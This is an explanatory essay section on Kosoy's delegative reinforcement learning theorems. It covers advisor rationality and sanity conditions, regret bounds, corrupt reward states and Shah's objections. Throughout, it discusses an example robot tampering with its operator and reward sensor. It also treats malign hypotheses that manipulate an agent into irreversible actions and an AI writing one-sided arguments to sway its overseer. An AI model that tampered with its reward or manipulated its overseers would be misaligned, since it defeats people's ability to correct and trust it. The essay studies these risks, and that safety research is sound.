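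### The β-rational advisor

An advisor is *strictly β-rational* if, after every history, the probability of each action a satisfies

P(a) ≤ e^(−β(V − Q(a))) · P(the advisor's likeliest action)

V − Q(a) is the value the agent loses by taking a once and behaving optimally afterwards. With a larger β, the advisor makes serious mistakes less often. The condition also implies that the advisor's most likely action is optimal, because any action that loses value must be strictly less likely than the most likely one.

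In the simplest form of the theorem, a countable set of hypotheses is learnable if the advisor is β-rational under each of them and β/t^(2/3) tends to infinity.

The advisor in the running example fails the condition. Idling for one step in Served loses 0.6 of reward, or about 0.6/t in normalised value. The advisor is as likely to idle as to serve, so the inequality holds only for β = 0. Suppose the robot knows where its actions lead but not whether its designers want it in Served or in Idle, so a second hypothesis swaps the true rewards of those two states. If the advisor picks serve and idle equally often under both hypotheses, the robot can't learn from the advice which hypothesis is right, however often it asks. It does learn that the advisor never tampers.

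A very slight preference would do. The condition for idling is

P(idle) / P(serve) ≤ e^(−0.6β/t)

If β is only a little above t^(2/3), the exponent is on the order of t^(−1/3), which goes to zero as t grows. The table shows how many delegations the robot would need on average to go from even odds to 99.9% confidence in the right hypothesis, with a horizon of a million steps. Under the second hypothesis, the advisor's preference is reversed.

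| Serve / idle | Largest β that fits | Delegations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 50.15% / 49.85% | 10,000, or t^(2/3) | about 384,000 |
| 51.5% / 48.5% | 100,000, or 10 · t^(2/3) | about 3,800 |
| 65% / 35% | 1,000,000, or t | about 40 |

The second row is the borderline case. Detecting a bias of size d in a coin takes on the order of 1/d² tosses, and here d is on the order of t^(−1/3), so the number of delegations grows like t^(2/3). With a horizon of a billion steps, the borderline advisor would require about 38 million delegations, or 4% of the horizon, compared with 38% in the table. In the third row, the delegations reduce the robot's total reward by about 1,100 units, out of about 800,000 it could earn.

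A constant preference, as in the last row, is stronger than the theorem requires. Kosoy makes the same point about an advisor who applies a softmax with a constant parameter to the next reward, which gives β proportional to t if rewards in the environment depend only on the latest action and observation. That restriction matters. If the robot's advisor looked only at the next reward, with the same softmax that produces 65/35 between serving and idling, it would tamper more than one time in five. The condition is lenient about wasted steps but extremely strict about traps such as tampering, which lowers normalised value by about 0.8 rather than 0.8/t, so an advisor with β = t may tamper only with a relative probability of about e^(−0.8t).

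Kosoy called the requirement that the best action be the advisor's most likely one "rather strong" in a follow-up, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017). In that paper, the agent sees the reward, and a sane advisor is enough.

### Where the two-thirds comes from

The proof constructs an explicit policy for N hypotheses. The agent starts by assigning them equal probabilities, updates these after each observation, and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls to t^(−1/3) or below. At each step, it computes the expected loss V − Q(a) of every action under its current beliefs. If the smallest expected loss is below a threshold ε, the agent takes the corresponding action. Otherwise it delegates.

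Total regret is the discounted sum of the losses V − Q at each step, so we can add up the losses from the two kinds of step separately.

When the agent acts alone, its expected loss is less than ε per step, or at most about tε over the roughly t steps that matter.

When the agent delegates, it bears the loss from the advisor's mistakes. The advisor takes an action that loses x with probability at most e^(−βx), so that action contributes at most x·e^(−βx) to the expected loss. This product is at most 1/(eβ), so with |A| actions, the expected loss from one delegation is at most |A|/(eβ).

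The agent delegates only when every action has an expected loss of at least ε. No single action is then nearly optimal under all the hypotheses the agent still considers possible, so a β-rational advisor must behave differently under different hypotheses. The advisor's probabilities differ across hypotheses by on the order of βε, and each delegation yields on the order of β²ε² units of information. Since the agent initially lacks only ln N units of information, it delegates at most on the order of 1/(β²ε²) times.

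Now let the threshold be ε = t^(−c)/β and choose c:

loss from acting alone ≈ t · t^(−c)/β = t^(1−c)/β

loss from delegating ≈ t^(2c) · 1/β = t^(2c)/β

A lower threshold makes the agent ask the advisor more often, which reduces the first loss and increases the second. The larger of the two is smallest when 1 − c = 2c, which gives c = 1/3. Both losses are then about t^(2/3)/β, which tends to zero exactly when β grows faster than t^(2/3).

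The running example shows why the borderline is not enough for this policy. If β = t^(2/3), the threshold is 1/t. A robot that considers its two hypotheses equally likely expects to lose 0.3/t per step if it picks one, which is below the threshold, so it never asks. If β is ten times as large, the threshold is 0.1/t, and the robot asks until it is five-sixths sure. It then settles on one action permanently, because in this example its own actions provide no further evidence about the reward. The remaining doubt shrinks to zero only as β/t^(2/3) grows without limit.

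The full bound on regret, averaged over the hypotheses, is

(1/t + 1 + 8|A|³ ln N / (e(1 − 1/e)²)) · t^(2/3)/β + (N − 1)/t^(1/3)

The last term covers the risk that the agent drops the true hypothesis. These constants are too loose for practical use. For three actions and two hypotheses, the proof allows about 125·t^(2/3) delegations, which is less than the horizon only when t exceeds about two million. With a thousand hypotheses, the last term alone stays above 0.1 until t is about 10¹². The theorem gives no rate for infinitely many hypotheses.

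### Can an imperfect advisor keep the agent out of traps?

Tom Everitt, first author on the corrupt reward paper, raised a worry in the comments on the essay. If the advisor is a soft maximiser, which takes worse actions less often but never rules them out, it must have some chance of falling into the trap.

Kosoy agreed but replied that this chance tends to zero as t grows, and gave an example with three actions. One leads to a trap with reward 0 forever, one wastes a step, and one earns 1. Since β must exceed t^(2/3), the probability that the advisor enters the trap shrinks faster than e^(−t^(2/3)), up to constants in the exponent. The advisor needs to prefer earning 1 to wasting a step only by a factor slightly above 1. For the service robot with a horizon of 1,000 steps, the lower limit on β is 100, and at that limit the relative probability of tampering is at most about 10⁻³⁵.

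Everitt then asked why the agent shouldn't always let the advisor choose. In the three-action example, an agent that always delegates can count on little more than half the attainable value, because the advisor wastes nearly half the steps. An agent that learns from the advisor eventually gets almost all of that value. Kosoy adds that the theorem still holds with an extra penalty for each delegation.

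Rewards in this framework are bounded and discounted, so no action can be infinitely bad. An agent that falls into a trap loses a fixed share of the total value, so it can accept the risk as long as the probability tends to zero. This answers Everitt's objection that if some action might be infinitely bad, asking the advisor would always be worthwhile, however small the probability. As t grows, the agent delegates more times in total but in a shrinking share of its steps.

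Everitt's last argument was that a soft maximiser takes any action that loses a bounded amount of value with positive probability, and traps lose only a bounded amount. An agent that relies on such an advisor therefore falls into a trap with some probability p > 0, and its regret over t steps is at least proportional to pt. Given this regret, Everitt questioned how the agent could attain most of the value.

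The derivation is valid for a fixed agent and a fixed advisor. Kosoy's answer is that both depend on the horizon. If the probability of falling into the trap is p(t) and tends to zero, then p(t)·t grows more slowly than t, and the average loss per step vanishes. (Kosoy's discounting, as opposed to a sharp cut-off after t steps, makes no essential difference.)

This settles the mathematical question, but it requires the advisor to become more careful as γ approaches 1, which a human operator wouldn't do. If the chance of a fatal slip stays fixed, the theorem no longer applies, although the agent may still do well. Suppose the operator tampers by mistake once in a million delegations. With the clear preference of 65/35, the robot needs about 40 delegations, and the risk is 0.004%. With 51.5/48.5, it needs about 3,800, and the risk is nearly 0.4%. An advisor with a clear preference is safer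 partly because the robot can stop asking sooner.

### Corruption as an avoidable event

So far, we have assumed that the advisor is reliable after every history. The corruption in Tampered doesn't break this assumption in the running example, because every action there leads back to Tampered. No action is worse than another, so any advice counts as β-rational. Corrupt advice can do harm only where some actions are worse than others.

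Suppose therefore that *serve* and *idle* lead out of Tampered, as they do elsewhere. The robot then loses only about 0.8/t from one step in Tampered. But the advisor there approves of every action, including staying, and a robot that stays forever still loses about 0.8.

Kosoy represents corruption as an event, defined by the set of histories in which it has happened. Once it has happened, it remains true of every later history. For the robot, the event is "has been in Tampered". The event is *avoidable* if there is a metapolicy such that

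1. its regret tends to zero, and
2. the probability that the event happens within the first D(t) steps tends to zero, for some D that grows faster than t.

Rewards after D(t) steps hardly count, since D(t) is many times the horizon. For the robot, the event is avoidable because serving forever loses no reward and never leads to Tampered.

The advisor may do anything after corruption occurs. Before then, it must be strictly β-rational for an altered reward function, under which the agent follows the worst possible policy from corruption onward. In the robot's case, the worst policy is to stay in Tampered and earn 0, so the advisor must treat tampering as a loss of 0.8 rather than 0.8/t. At a horizon of 1,000 with β = 100, this lowers the highest permitted relative probability of tampering from 0.92 to about 10⁻³⁵.

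The printed formula for the altered reward does not match this description. Kosoy writes −υ for the world in which each reward r becomes 1 − r, and sets the reward after corruption to V^(−υ), the best value in that flipped world at the moment of corruption. But the best value in the flipped world is 1 minus the worst value in the original. In Tampered it is 1, so the advisor would have to regard tampering as the best possible outcome. The formula should be

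reward after corruption = 1 − V^(−υ) = the value of the worst policy

This agrees with Kosoy's prose. The proof also depends on it, because one step works only if the altered reward never raises the value of any policy.

With this correction, the theorem for strictly β-rational advisors applies under the altered reward, because nothing that happens after the event affects the agent's score, so it doesn't matter that the advice has become arbitrary. The altered value of a policy is never higher than its true value. Some metapolicy avoids the event and loses almost no value, so the best altered value is close to the best true value. A metapolicy that does nearly as well as possible under the altered reward therefore does so under the true reward too.

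Kosoy considers the rule much too demanding. By the time corruption occurs, the agent may have learned enough to notice it and continue without the advisor. Even an agent relying only on its prior can usually do better than the worst policy.

A commenter on the essay raises a different objection, that avoidability is nearly empty for harms that don't last. The commenter imagines being hit in the face with a brick on round 2. If the injury does no lasting harm, a metapolicy can get hit every time and still have vanishing regret. The commenter concludes that policies that never dodge are enough to make being hit before round 3 count as "avoidable".

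This example depends on a misreading. The commenter takes D to grow more slowly than t and sets it to 1, so round 2 falls outside the period that counts. In Kosoy's definition, D grows faster than t, so for long horizons D covers round 2 and the metapolicy has to dodge.

Part of the objection still holds. Avoidability requires only that some metapolicy avoids the event, and the theorem guarantees the agent's value but not its behaviour. The policy in the proof stays out of Tampered because it optimises the altered reward, under which it would lose 0.8 by visiting once. A Bayesian agent that maximises true reward loses only 0.8/t from a brief visit, and the theorem doesn't rule out such a visit. If the designers object to the robot tampering with its operator for ten minutes, they need a guarantee that isn't based on average reward.

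### Corruption by degrees

The event either has happened or hasn't, but an operator can be slightly tired or half persuaded. In November 2017, Kosoy replaced the definition in *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, where DIRL is short for the title of the first essay. The new definition has no separate event. It uses a function L, which gives a number from 0 to infinity for each history and action and can be read as the advisor's reluctance to take that action. An advisor is β-rational if

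1. after every history, some action has L = 0
2. P(a) = e^(−βL(a)) · P(the advisor's likeliest action)
3. under any policy, the expected discounted sum of L is at least the expected discounted sum of the true losses V − Q, apart from an error that vanishes as t grows

The first two conditions translate the advisor's probabilities into reluctance, which is infinite for an action the advisor never takes. The third adds the substantive requirement that the advisor's reluctance cover the true losses over a whole course of action, whereas strict β-rationality requires this at every step.

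The 50/50 advisor still fails because it shows no reluctance to idle, even though a robot that idles forever loses about 0.6. It would pass if its reluctance to idle were at least 0.6/t and its reluctance to tamper were also high enough.

How reluctant the advisor must be to tamper depends on what happens in Tampered. If the advisor approves of everything there, its reluctance is zero from then on, and a robot that stays loses about 0.8 in total. Its reluctance to tamper must then be at least about 0.8, the same as under the old rule, because it has to cover in advance all the losses the advisor will later fail to signal. If the advisor never tampers, its reluctance to do so is infinite, and the advisor may be arbitrarily bad in Tampered.

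Partial corruption costs less. Suppose that before corruption the advisor's reluctance is at least V − Q, and afterwards it can fall short of V − Q by up to δ at each step. Let m be the last step before corruption. Then it is enough that

Σ from n = 0 to m of e^(−n/t) · (L − V + Q) ≥ δ · e^(−(m+1)/t) / (1 − e^(−1/t))

The left side is the surplus reluctance built up before corruption, and the right side is the discounted sum of all possible shortfalls afterwards. The printed left side is L − V − Q, which must be a slip, because an advisor whose reluctance exactly matched the true loss would then have a surplus of −2Q instead of zero.

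Suppose an advisor becomes less watchful in Tampered but doesn't give up entirely. The true loss from staying there for a step is 0.8/t, and the advisor's reluctance to stay is 0.5/t. The shortfall is δ = 0.3/t per step, or about 0.3 over the horizon, so the advisor's reluctance to enter Tampered needs to be only slightly above 0.3. At t = 1,000 and β = 100, the advisor may now tamper with a relative probability of about 10⁻¹³. The old rule would have required 10⁻³⁵, because it treats every corruption as total. But if δ stayed fixed while t grew, the necessary surplus would be about δt, and only an advisor who practically never entered Tampered could provide it.

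The theorem still holds, with the same growth condition on β and an extra error term that tends to zero. The only change to the policy in the proof is that the agent now decides whether to act alone by averaging L over its hypotheses. It therefore considers how reluctant the advisor would be to take an action, instead of how much value the action would lose. As a result, the agent judges a visit to Tampered as bad before the robot enters, whatever the advisor would say once the robot was there.

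Neither version helps if corruption builds up gradually through actions the advisor takes willingly. An operator who enjoys flattery may happily approve the first compliment and each one after it, with slightly less judgement each time. The third condition requires that, at some point, the advisor's reluctance was great enough to cover the eventual loss. If it wasn't, the theorem does not apply.

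### What the advisor has to know

The conditions on the advisor refer to true Q-values, so an advisor can satisfy them only if it effectively knows how the environment works. Kosoy calls this unrealistic. But the theorem needs some assumption of this kind, because an agent with no outside knowledge of where the traps are faces the same problem as in the earlier two-action example.

Kosoy argues that a designer can reasonably ask the agent to do as well as possible given the designer's own knowledge. The designer could write that knowledge into the agent's prior by hand, but Corollary 1 of the essay shows that delegation can transmit it instead.

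In the corollary, the advisor has a probability distribution over environments and is β-rational for the resulting mixture, so it acts sensibly given its beliefs. The agent is unsure what kind of advisor it has and which environment it is in. Its prior must treat the advisor's beliefs as *calibrated*. Given that the advisor assigns probability 0.9 to some environment, the agent must also assign it 0.9. As t grows, the agent's expected value, averaged over environments according to the advisor's beliefs, then approaches the most that any policy could achieve by the same measure.

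Suppose the robot has a fourth action, *upgrade*. The advisor believes that upgrading leads to a permanent state with reward 1 with probability 0.9, and to a permanent state with reward 0 with probability 0.1. Upgrading is worth about 0.9 and serving 0.8, so a β-rational advisor upgrades, and the robot does the same. If upgrading in fact leads to the state with reward 0, the robot is stuck there, but its behaviour is still optimal under the corollary. If the advisor's probability should have been 0.5 instead of 0.9, upgrading is worth less than serving, but the robot still upgrades because its prior assumes the advisor's odds are right.

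Corollary 2 gives a stronger result when the environments that the advisor considers possible form a learnable set. The agent then approaches the best value for the actual environment, since it can safely find out whatever the advisor didn't know. This doesn't help the robot with the upgrade action, because it can only find out where *upgrade* leads by taking it, and it can't return from either destination.

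## Delegating when the agent sees a reward it cannot always trust

When the advisor's choices were the service robot's only evidence about the reward, an advisor who served and idled equally often could not teach the robot its goal. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* also gives the agent a reward signal. The advisor then only has to avoid traps and occasionally act nearly optimally, because the agent can use the reward to learn which of the advisor's actions are worth copying.

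The drawback is that the agent again has a sensor that can go wrong. Kosoy first proves a regret bound for a sensor that always works and then extends it to environments with corrupt states, in which neither the reward nor the advisor is reliable.

### Lasting losses and temporary ones

The definition of a sane advisor has to treat idling, which wastes a step, differently from tampering, which ruins everything afterwards. Kosoy does this by writing the Q-value as a power series in 1−γ:

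Q(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) + Q₁(s, a) · (1−γ) + Q₂(s, a) · (1−γ)² + …

Every finite MDP has such a series once γ is close enough to 1. (Kosoy also divides the k-th term by k!, which changes none of the comparisons below.) For the service robot in Served, using true reward, the series are short enough to write out in full:

| Action in Served | Q-value |
|---|---|
| serve | 0.8 |
| idle | 0.8 − 0.6(1−γ) + 0.6(1−γ)² |
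| tamper | 0.8(1−γ) |

Q₀ is the value that remains as γ approaches 1, so an action that lowers it does permanent damage. Tampering lowers it from 0.8 to 0. Q₁ measures one-off gains and losses in ordinary units of reward, because a value is the discounted total reward multiplied by 1−γ. Idling once loses 0.6 units.

Let A₀(s) be the set of actions with the highest Q₀ in state s. Let A₁(s) be the set of actions in A₀(s) with the highest Q₁, and let A₂(s) be the set of actions in A₁(s) with the highest Q₂. In Served, A₀ consists of *serve* and *idle*, while A₁ and A₂ contain only *serve*.

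An advisor is *ε-sane* if, after every history,

- it takes only actions in A₀
- it takes some action in A₁ with probability greater than ε

The number ε can be small, but it must not shrink as the horizon grows. The 50/50 advisor qualifies for any ε below 1/2, and an advisor who idles 99 times in 100 qualifies with ε just under 0.01. Neither is β-rational in the sense of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which requires the best action to be the advisor's most likely one. Sanity is the stricter requirement on traps, however, because it rules out tampering entirely, while β-rationality allows it with a very small probability.

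In the 2019 paper, Kosoy tightens the definition slightly by requiring the advisor to give probability greater than ε to an action that is exactly optimal for every γ close enough to 1. For the robot, that action is again *serve*.

Sanity is a weak condition, so an agent that always delegates to a sane advisor may achieve very little. In Kosoy's example, a bandit problem, no action is a trap, so an advisor who picks actions at random is sane. Unless all the actions have the same expected reward, an agent that always delegates to this advisor loses a fixed expected amount of reward at every step compared with taking the best action.

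### When the agent asks

The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing the transitions and the advisor. It divides time into blocks of T steps and uses *posterior sampling*, a standard technique. An agent using this technique draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. Kosoy adds a check before each action. The 2019 version works as follows.

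1. At the start of a block, the agent draws a hypothesis.
2. At each step, it looks up an action that is optimal under the drawn hypothesis and that the advisor would take with probability greater than ε under that hypothesis.
3. If the advisor has some chance of taking this action under *every* remaining hypothesis, the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent delegates.
4. The agent updates its probabilities and permanently discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.
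5. If it has discarded the hypothesis it drew, it spends the rest of the block taking any action that the advisor might take under all the remaining hypotheses. If there is no such action, it delegates.

A sane advisor never enters a trap. So if the true hypothesis is still among those remaining, an action that passes the check in step 3 can't lead into one. The agent doesn't need to have seen the advisor take that action in that state, since the hypotheses specify what the advisor might do there.

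Discarding hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks. If it kept every hypothesis that the evidence hadn't strictly ruled out, it would have to delegate whenever even one of them, however improbable, implied that the advisor would never take the action in question. But the agent may discard the true hypothesis by mistake. The probability of this is at most η in each round of discarding, and there are at most N−1 rounds before nothing is left to discard, so the total risk is at most η(N−1).

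### The robot with unlabelled buttons

Suppose the robot has three buttons, A, B and C. It knows that one serves, one idles and one tampers, and it knows the rewards in the three states, but it doesn't know which button is which. There are six ways to match the buttons to the actions, so it has six hypotheses, each with probability 1/6. It also knows that the advisor serves half the time, idles half the time and never tampers.

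Suppose the robot draws a hypothesis under which A is the serving button. Under two of the six hypotheses, A tampers and the advisor would therefore never press it, so the robot delegates. If the advisor presses C and the robot stays in Served, C is the serving button. The robot still can't tell A and B apart, but it doesn't need to, because it can keep pressing C.

If the advisor's button leads to Idle instead, two hypotheses remain, and they differ only in which of the other two buttons serves and which tampers. Any proposal to serve now fails the check, so the robot has to delegate again. It never presses *tamper*, and it needs two delegations on average because each one has an even chance of revealing the serving button.

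The method wastes some steps. Suppose the robot drew the hypothesis that A serves, and the advisor pressed A and landed in Idle. The robot discards that hypothesis, but A is then the only button it can safely press, so it presses A and idles until the block ends. It asks the advisor again in the next block. With a horizon of 10,000 steps and blocks of about ten steps, the robot loses on average fewer than five units of reward to the whole search, out of the roughly 8,000 it can earn.

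The 50/50 advisor is useful here because the robot already knows each state's reward, so the advisor only has to show it which buttons are safe.

### The regret bound

The proof adds up four sources of loss. In the table, b is roughly the most reward that the agent can lose from a recoverable mistake, averaged over the hypotheses. For the robot, b is 0.6.

| Source of the loss | Size, up to a constant factor |
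|---|---|
| discarding the true hypothesis | ηN |
| ending a block in a worse position than the best policy would | b/T |
| following a wrong hypothesis | √((1−γ) · T · ln N / η) |
| delegating | (1−γ) · T · (ln N / η²) · (1/ε + number of actions) |

An agent that follows a wrong hypothesis loses only a limited amount of reward, because the rewards it collects expose the error. If the agent would collect the same rewards whichever hypothesis is true, its current policy loses nothing. If the rewards would differ, the agent learns something about which hypothesis is true by collecting them. It initially lacks only ln N units of information, so it can't keep losing much for long.

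The same reasoning limits the number of delegations. When the agent delegates because an action failed the check, the probability that the advisor takes this action more than a fraction ε of the time is at least η, and so is the probability that the advisor never takes it. Each such delegation therefore yields information on the order of ηε, so the expected number of delegations is at most on the order of ln N/(ηε).

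A higher threshold η means fewer delegations but more risk of losing the truth. Longer blocks mean fewer costly changes of plan but more time spent on wrong hypotheses. If η shrinks like (1−γ)^(1/4) and T grows like (1−γ)^(−1/4), all four losses shrink at the same rate:

regret ≤ constant · (1−γ)^(1/4) = constant · t^(−1/4)

A horizon 16 times longer therefore halves the bound, and one 10,000 times longer cuts it to a tenth. The total loss of reward grows like t^(3/4), compared with t^(2/3) in the earlier setting, which had a more demanding advisor. The number of delegations grows only like t^(1/4), so it doubles when the horizon is 16 times longer. The agent has to choose η and T in advance for a particular horizon, so an agent tuned for a thousand steps has no guarantee over a million.

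The constant is large. In the 2019 paper it is a universal number C multiplied by

(N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + number of actions) · (b + 1))^(1/4)

For the robot with unlabelled buttons, this expression is about 29. Even if C were 1, the horizon would have to exceed 1.6 million steps for the bound to fall below 0.8, which is the loss of a robot that earns nothing. But the robot actually finds the right button after about two questions. Doubling the number of hypotheses would require a horizon more than 64 times as long for the same bound. Kosoy expects that other bounds are possible, for example in terms of the numbers of states and actions.

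The 2017 post extends the result from finitely many hypotheses to a countable set, which is learnable under the same conditions, though without a rate. The number of states must still be finite. Kosoy believes that the theory extends to many other environments but not all, and has constructed a counterexample with three actions, a, b and c. The agent receives no reward until it chooses c, at step τ. For the next τ steps, it receives rewards with a frequency equal to the share of a among its earlier actions or, in a second environment, the share of b. One wrong choice between a and b loses about one unit of reward, so a sane advisor may toss a coin each time. The agent then can't tell the two environments apart until it chooses c, after which it can't change its earlier choices. This can't happen in a finite MDP, because a finite MDP can't keep an unlimited count of past choices.

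### Locally sane advisors

So far the reward has been accurate everywhere. To allow for corruption, Kosoy picks out a set U of uncorrupt states, which must include the starting state. An advisor is *locally ε-sane* if four conditions hold in every state s in U:

1. If the advisor might take action a in s, then P(next state in U | s, a) = 1.
2. The advisor takes only actions in A₀(s).
3. The advisor takes some action in A₁(s) with probability greater than ε.
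4. Some action a in A₂(s) has P(next state in U | s, a) = 1.

The definition requires that the advisor never causes corruption, never does lasting damage and sometimes does nearly the best thing. It also requires that it be possible to act almost optimally without leaving the uncorrupt states. It does not constrain the advisor's behavior outside U.

The robot's advisor meets the conditions for any ε below 1/2 because Served and Idle make up U, the advisor's two actions lead only to these states, and *serve* is optimal to every order. Tampered is outside U, so what the advisor approves of there doesn't matter.

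In the running example, the rule against lasting damage already stops the advisor from causing corruption, because Tampered is a trap. Suppose again that *serve* and *idle* lead out of Tampered. A visit then causes a single loss of only 0.8 units, so *tamper* belongs to A₀. The rule against lasting damage alone would let the advisor tamper regularly, but the ban on causing corruption still excludes it.

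The requirement that the agent can do well without leaving U fails if the best policy passes through a corrupt state. For example, the robot might earn 0.9 per step in another building, but only by crossing a corridor where its sensor doesn't work. The theorem then doesn't apply, even though the robot could safely earn 0.8 per step where it is. The requirement also fails if every action has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the sensor, because the probability of staying in U must be exactly 1.

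### Turning corruption into a trap

Kosoy replaces all the corrupt states in each hypothesis with a single state that has reward 0 and that no action leads out of. Transitions among uncorrupt states stay the same, and the probability that an action leads out of U becomes the probability that it leads to the new state. The agent then runs the algorithm described above on the modified hypotheses. Entering a corrupt state now counts as falling into a trap, so the agent doesn't need a separate mechanism for corruption.

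The replacement does not change the running example, because Tampered already has a true reward of 0 and no exit. In the version with exits, it makes the hypothesis much more pessimistic than the truth, because one visit now appears to lower normalised value by 0.8 rather than 0.8/t.

Three steps carry the regret bound over to the real environment:

- By the original theorem, the agent's value in the modified environment is within constant · (1−γ)^(1/4) of the best value there.
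- The agent earns at least as much in the real environment, because the modification only ever lowers rewards.
- The best value in the modified environment is within constant · (1−γ) of the best real value, because the agent can act almost optimally without leaving U.

The definition goes as far as A₂ because of the last step. A policy that always picks actions from A₂ loses at most on the order of (1−γ)³ per step, or (1−γ)² over the whole horizon. The modification therefore leaves the first two terms of the value series unchanged. Sanity depends on exactly these two terms, so an advisor who is locally sane in the real environment is sane in the modified one.

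The pessimism also improves on the earlier guarantee for avoidable corruption, which limited the agent's loss of value but still allowed it to tamper with its operator for ten minutes. In the modified environment, tampering with probability p during the first t steps adds at least 0.8p/e, or about 0.3p, to the agent's regret. Since that regret tends to zero, so does the probability of tampering at all during those steps. This holds even if the robot could leave Tampered immediately.

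### What the hypotheses may disagree about

The corrupt-state theorem allows each hypothesis to have its own reward function and its own set of uncorrupt states. The only restriction is that if two hypotheses both place the agent in an uncorrupt state after the same history, they must assign the same reward to that history. This is because the history includes the sensor's readings, and in an uncorrupt state the reading is the true reward.

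The proof needs this restriction because the original theorem assumes one reward function for all hypotheses. An agent that follows a wrong hypothesis learns of its mistake from the rewards it collects. If two hypotheses assigned different true rewards to the same readings, the agent could lose reward indefinitely without any evidence of the loss.

The mirror world from the no-free-lunch theorem is therefore inadmissible. In that world, Served has a true reward of 0.2 and a reading of 0.8, so it would have to be corrupt. But the robot starts in Served, and the starting state must be uncorrupt under every hypothesis.

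Hypotheses may still disagree about corruption in other ways, including the one that the robot could never settle by observation. Under one hypothesis, Tampered is corrupt and its true reward is 0, while under the other, the reading of 1 is accurate. The restriction doesn't apply because they conflict only about a state that is corrupt under one of them. The advisor's behavior also differs between them. If Tampered's true reward is 1, then *tamper* is the only action in A₁, and a locally sane advisor must take it with probability greater than ε.

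In an example with ε = 0.1, the robot starts with even odds on two hypotheses. When it draws the hypothesis that Tampered has reward 1, it wants to tamper. Under the other hypothesis the advisor would never tamper, so the robot delegates. Each time the advisor does something else, the odds of the first hypothesis fall by at least a tenth. The robot discards that hypothesis once its probability is below 0.1, which is about the right threshold for a horizon of 10,000 steps. This takes at most 21 such delegations.

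All of this depends on the advisor knowing which world it is in. A sane advisor must sometimes tamper if the true reward in Tampered is 1, and never tamper if Tampered is corrupt. If the advisor is as unsure as the robot, it behaves the same way in both worlds, so the theorem covers at most one of them.

### What the 2019 paper leaves out

Kosoy's 2019 paper proves the bounds on regret and delegations for finitely many hypotheses, states and actions. All its hypotheses share one correct reward function, defined on states the agent can observe, so no state is corrupt. According to MIRI, Kosoy left out the application to corruption for lack of space, so the four conditions and the reduction to a trap appear only in the 2017 post.

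MIRI's notice overstates the omitted result in two ways. The agent may discard the true hypothesis and then tamper, and although the probability of this tends to zero, the notice states that tampering never happens. The notice also lists as a result that the advisor's actions do not lead to a corrupt state, which the definition of a locally sane advisor already assumes. The theorem adds that the agent's own actions very probably will not lead to one either.

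Michael Cohen questioned the proof in an unanswered comment on the 2017 post. Kosoy assumes, without loss of generality, that the agent can reach every state from the starting state, since one can discard any unreachable states. Cohen objected that discarding them might leave only one state, and suspected that the result applies only to *ergodic* MDPs, in which an agent can get from any state to any other.

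The doubt seems mistaken. The assumption is only about whether some sequence of actions leads from the start to a given state, and doesn't require a way back. The robot can reach all three states from Served, so no state is excluded, even though Tampered has no exit and the MDP isn't ergodic. If only the starting state remained, no action could take the agent anywhere else, and its regret would be zero.

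Cohen's other comment was two question marks after Kosoy's remark that standard regret bounds apply only in the episodic setting. The remark was too broad, because other regret bounds assume instead that there are no traps.

### Shah's objections

After the 2019 paper appeared, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wondered in a written discussion with Kosoy whether traps deserved so much attention. He thought an AI system was very unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident, and he worried much more about one that works against people and causes a catastrophe on purpose.

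Kosoy replied that most "intentional" catastrophes can also be seen as results of ignorance. An agent that hacks its own reward channel does so because it has the wrong model of where corruption lies. Kosoy's other example was a *malign hypothesis*, a hypothesis in the agent's prior that itself describes a scheming agent. Its predictions are correct until a chosen moment, after which they are designed to manipulate the real agent into doing something irreversible. At that moment the hypotheses differ on a critical action, so the agent delegates, and the advisor's choice counts against the malign hypothesis. This works only if the agent hasn't already discarded the true hypothesis. A malign hypothesis that predicted slightly better for long enough could push the true one below η before the critical moment.

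Shah also doubted that the method solved reward hacking. The algorithm in the paper maximises a given reward function and can't learn that it should be maximising another. He did not see it as much progress if the algorithm is safe because it never explores places where reward hacking could happen. Kosoy agreed that handling corruption requires a modified algorithm, described replacing corrupt states with a trap, and confirmed that this works by keeping the agent away from them. Kosoy then asked whether an agent should explore a state in which someone has scrambled a person's brain to make them give high rewards, and Shah agreed that it shouldn't.

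This left the problem of having the right hypotheses in the first place, which Shah suspected was the main difficulty. The running example supports him. Suppose that under every hypothesis the robot considers, the reading of 1 in Tampered is accurate and the advisor sometimes tampers. The action *tamper* then passes the check at once, and the robot tampers on its first move without asking the advisor. The real advisor never tampers, but the robot doesn't find this out because it asks only when its hypotheses disagree.

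Kosoy thought that the agent should start from something like a *universal prior*, which gives some probability to every computable hypothesis and more to simpler ones, or from an efficient substitute. Kosoy argued that choosing such a prior is no harder for safety than for capability, because a system intelligent enough to be dangerous has to model people anyway, so modelling the advisor adds little. Shah thought this was wrong but had trouble saying why. He expected the prior to contain many more hypotheses for capable behaviour than for behaviour that is both capable and safe, and he doubted that real systems would have an explicit prior at all. Kosoy answered that the prior need not be explicit, because an algorithm's prior, as Kosoy uses the term, is roughly the probability distribution for which its regret bound is best.

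Kosoy's argument has some merit. An agent that predicts its advisor well will predict that the advisor never tampers. If it also assumes the advisor is sane, it can infer that tampering isn't the best action, without a separate theory of sensor faults. But predicting the advisor well, however accurately, gives the agent no reason to assume the advisor is sane. The designers have to build in that assumption by excluding every hypothesis in which the Tampered state is attractive and the advisor ignores it.

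Shah's next example was an AI that has learned to maximise paperclips and builds a complicated gadget. The advisor doesn't realise that the gadget is a self-replicating nanorobot that will turn everything into paperclips. Kosoy expected the advisor never to do anything complicated that the advisor didn't understand, in which case the AI couldn't either. To keep this from being too restrictive, the advisor could write the reasoning for any complicated plan in a diary before acting on it. The AI would then have to write explanations that the advisor could have written and would find convincing. Kosoy conceded that this isn't enough protection against manipulation, since the AI could list every argument for a plan that the advisor might think of and none against it.

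Finally, Shah asked whether the approach is any safer than having a person review each of the AI's actions, or only takes less of the person's time. Kosoy said that the current version more or less only saves time, assuming a conservative reviewer. Over a horizon of 10,000 steps, a reviewer would have to judge about 10,000 actions, while the robot with unlabelled buttons asks twice on average. There may also be a small gain in safety, because the agent can't talk an advisor into a proposed action if the advisor chooses without seeing the proposal. The diary would give up part of that gain, since the agent would again be writing arguments for the advisor to read.

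## Advisors who cannot avoid every catastrophe

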